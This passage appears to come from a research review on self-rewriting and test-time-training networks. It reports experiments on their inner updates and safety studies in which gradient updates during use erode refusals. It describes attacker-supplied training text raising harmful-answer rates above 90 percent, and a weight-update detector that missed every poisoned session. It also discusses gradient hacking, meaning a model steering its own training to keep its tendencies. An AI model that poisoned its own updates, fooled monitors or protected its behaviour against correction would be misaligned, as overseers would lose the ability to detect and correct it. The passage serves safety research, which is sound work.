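Shen and colleagues also reordered eight examples in the prompt, and LLaMA's predictions changed. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result in any order, but gradient descent that processes one example at a time can depend on order, so this result is not decisive evidence against the equivalence. However, learning from the prompt and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

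In the clearest successes, the network was tiny and the researchers already had a candidate rule to compare it with. Researchers studying a self-steering rule in a large model would probably have neither advantage.

### What researchers can record

Self-rewriting layers avoid part of this problem because engineers wrote the form of the update. In a delta-rule layer, researchers can record the key, value and write strength for every token, and subtract W(t−1) from W(t) to get the exact change in the weights.

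In their game experiments, Irie and colleagues found that all four write strengths of their self-referential matrix varied with the input, but only between 0.50 and 0.65, although the sigmoid function allows anything from 0 to 1. If a stored value is 3 and its target is 5, a strength of 0.50 moves it to 4 and a strength of 0.65 moves it to 4.3. They found the numbers hard to interpret further, and noted that the effect of a write also depends on its key and query.

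Researchers who recorded only write strengths could miss that a network had stopped learning, because the strengths could still look normal. In the equations, the matrix changes in proportion to the difference between what it returns for the query and what it returns for the key. If the query and key are the same, the difference is zero and nothing changes, even at a write strength of 0.65. Researchers would notice this if they also recorded the weight changes, but they still wouldn't know why the network had produced a matching query and key.

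Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that when the learning algorithm is learned, learning becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases that come from the data. In ordinary training, engineers know the update rule and only have to work out what the network learned. In a self-referential network, they also have to work out the rule, which can change from one token to the next.

### What researchers can change

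Researchers can learn more by blocking the writes, limiting their size, or replacing the fast weights with those from another run. Peng and colleagues limited the size of the writes to keep VisionHOPE stable. *Modular TTT* (2026) divides the inner learner of a test-time training layer into separate parts, so engineers can change one part at a time.

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) ran several such tests on two trained language models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models' TTT-Linear layers take a gradient step on a squared error as they process text. Hu left the slow weights unchanged, altered only the inner updates, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

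| Inner update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the memory's current prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Same, with the original gradient size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No writes | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Writes in the opposite direction | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Blocking the models' writes increased perplexity more than fourfold, so the models clearly depend on them. But subtracting what the memory currently predicts, which distinguishes the delta rule from an additive one, mattered little on this text. Hu cautions that the models may have seen the book in training and that the test included no facts that change partway through. The altered update also still depended on the current fast weights, so it was not purely additive.

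Hu's analysis also shows why a layer's stated loss can be misleading. A squared error normally leads to the delta rule. But TTT-Linear normalises the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target, so the prediction's overall size does not affect the loss. At the start of training, the term that would subtract the prediction almost completely cancels out. It reappears only as training gives the dimensions different scales, called gains. In the trained models, this term was 25 to 32 percent of the size of the whole gradient.

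A simple summary of the gains, such as how much they vary, is not enough to determine how much of the term survives. If the normalised prediction is (1, −1, 1, −1), the part that comes from the scaled prediction cancels completely when the squared gains are (1, 2, 1, 2), but some of it remains when they are (1, 1, 2, 2), which vary by the same amount. So researchers have to measure the gradient on real inputs.

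In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) raise a broader doubt about inner objectives. They studied layers whose inner loss trains them to store values under keys. Taking more inner gradient steps reduced this loss but made the models perform worse. They then retrained models from scratch with the inner updates reversed, so that each step increased the inner loss. In a third version, each layer read its memory with the key instead of the query.

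| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Image classifier, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34 |
| Reversed inner updates | 16.19 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 79.18 |

Liu and colleagues prove that even layers with several levels of fast weights can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. They interpret the inner loop as a learned way of mixing information, and conclude that these layers do not work by storing and retrieving associations.

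Hu accepts the retraining result but not every conclusion it might suggest. Some of these layers use the loss −v · (Wk). A normal step on this loss adds v ⊗ k to the memory, and a reversed step subtracts it. If the memory starts at zero, a key of 1 and a value of 2 store 2 with a normal step and −2 with a reversed one. If retraining also reverses the sign with which the rest of the network reads the memory, the output is 2 in both cases. So the reversed network may store the same associations with the opposite sign. The last row of Hu's first test shows the effect of reversal when the rest of the network cannot adjust. Direction also mattered when Hu trained small classifiers with an ordinary squared error. Normal updates led to 79.5 percent accuracy and reversed ones to 70.4 percent.

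The same inner loss can serve different purposes depending on the slow weights that supply the targets and use the results, so knowing the loss is not enough to know what a network is learning. A researcher looking for self-steering would have to trace an inner update to its effect on behaviour.

### Safety studies of models that train while in use

Some language models continue ordinary gradient training while people use them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that update anything from a few normalisation settings to every weight. Engineers choose the update rule in most of these systems, so the models have less control over their updates than a self-referential matrix does. But safety researchers have begun to test how the updates affect behaviour learned in earlier training, such as refusing harmful requests.

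In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied models that take a few gradient steps before answering and then return to their original weights. They measured the share of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. When the models trained only on the text of the request, the average share rose from 4 to 17 percent. When an attacker could supply other training text, it rose above 90 percent.

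Training on the request alone affected some models more than others. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed close to their original rates, though Antonelli and colleagues say that better-tuned settings might have weakened them too. The effect was sometimes smaller after more steps. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 16 percent after one step but was at only 2 percent after five. The researchers found that a model can overfit to a single prompt and produce meaningless text that an automated judge mistakes for a harmful answer. Without a correction, this inflated some results by up to 13 percentage points.

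The model has more influence in test-time reinforcement learning, where it produces several answers to a question and training rewards those that agree with the majority. Its current tendencies determine the direction of its next update, so it steers its own training, though without any purpose. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added harmful requests to the training questions. One model had already answered 78 percent of a test set of such requests harmfully, and training reinforced this behaviour. Models that mostly refused became safer. This shift towards safety was the stronger effect, which the paper attributes to majority voting producing a clear signal in favour of refusal.

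### Separating the effect of weights from the effect of context

When a model learns during a conversation, earlier messages can affect its behaviour both by remaining in its context and by changing its weights. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, separated the two effects by running the same user messages through pairs of sessions, one with weight updates and one without. The updates changed a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and lasted until the session ended. Across four models, turning updates on increased the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a single attempt by an average of 13 percentage points.

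The researchers then combined the conversation from one session with the adapter from another. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-8B, gave a harmful answer on a single attempt.

| Conversation history | Original adapter (%) | Updated adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59 | 66 |
| From the session with updates | 60 | 73 |
| None | 1 | 8 |

The conversation had a larger effect than the updated adapter, but the adapter made harmful answers more common with every conversation history. Most of that increase disappeared when the model answered the same messages but trained on unrelated or harmless text, so the content of the updates mattered, not just the change in weights.

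Monitoring the weights was much less successful. Antonelli and colleagues' detector, which checks whether an update makes a fixed set of harmful answers more probable, worked well on their own attacks. But when Feng and colleagues applied it to 100 sessions with Qwen3-8B, 73 of which ended in a harmful answer, it flagged none. A version that checked every update flagged 80 percent of these sessions but also 81 percent of ordinary conversations. The weight changes were probably too narrow for the detector to pick up. Without any conversation history, the updated adapter raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 8 percent for the request in its own session, but only to 2.1 percent for other requests. A filter that read the messages before the model trained on them caught all 100 sessions.

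### How far the findings apply to gradient hacking

The experimental methods carry over best to ordinary models. Engineers can save a model's weights during training, record its gradients, and repeat the training with only one influence removed. Swapping saved weights, as Feng and colleagues did, would help show whether a suspicious behaviour comes from a particular stretch of training. Such experiments take less computation in self-rewriting networks, because each sequence is a complete episode of learning and researchers can run thousands without retraining the model.

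The results themselves carry over less well to gradient hackers, which would have to learn to influence their later weights without the reward that an outer loop gives a self-writing network. Experiments on self-writing networks can show what learned steering looks like and which tools detect it, but they reveal little about how often ordinary training would produce it.

The safety studies are closer in that they used ordinary language models. But in the sessions that Feng and colleagues ran, the model's own replies never entered the training data, so the model had no opportunity to influence the gradient as the user did. Test-time reinforcement learning is a better comparison because the model's behaviour does determine its updates. The results show that existing tendencies can be self-reinforcing, but not that a model would choose its answers to protect a tendency.

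These studies also provide some evidence about whether trained behaviour resists change. In the smaller models, a few gradient steps often weakened refusals, so safety training had not made the refusals resistant to further training. The two larger models did resist training on the request alone, but this resistance need not be purposeful, since the same small update may simply disturb a larger model less. Neither model resisted when an attacker supplied the training text.

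Tools that read a layer's keys, values and write strengths would be of little direct use against gradient hacking in an ordinary transformer, which has no such record of its updates. If von Oswald and colleagues are right about where inner learning happens, researchers would have to look for it in the activations, using probes and comparisons like theirs. So far, those methods have clearly identified an update rule only in small networks trained on artificial tasks.
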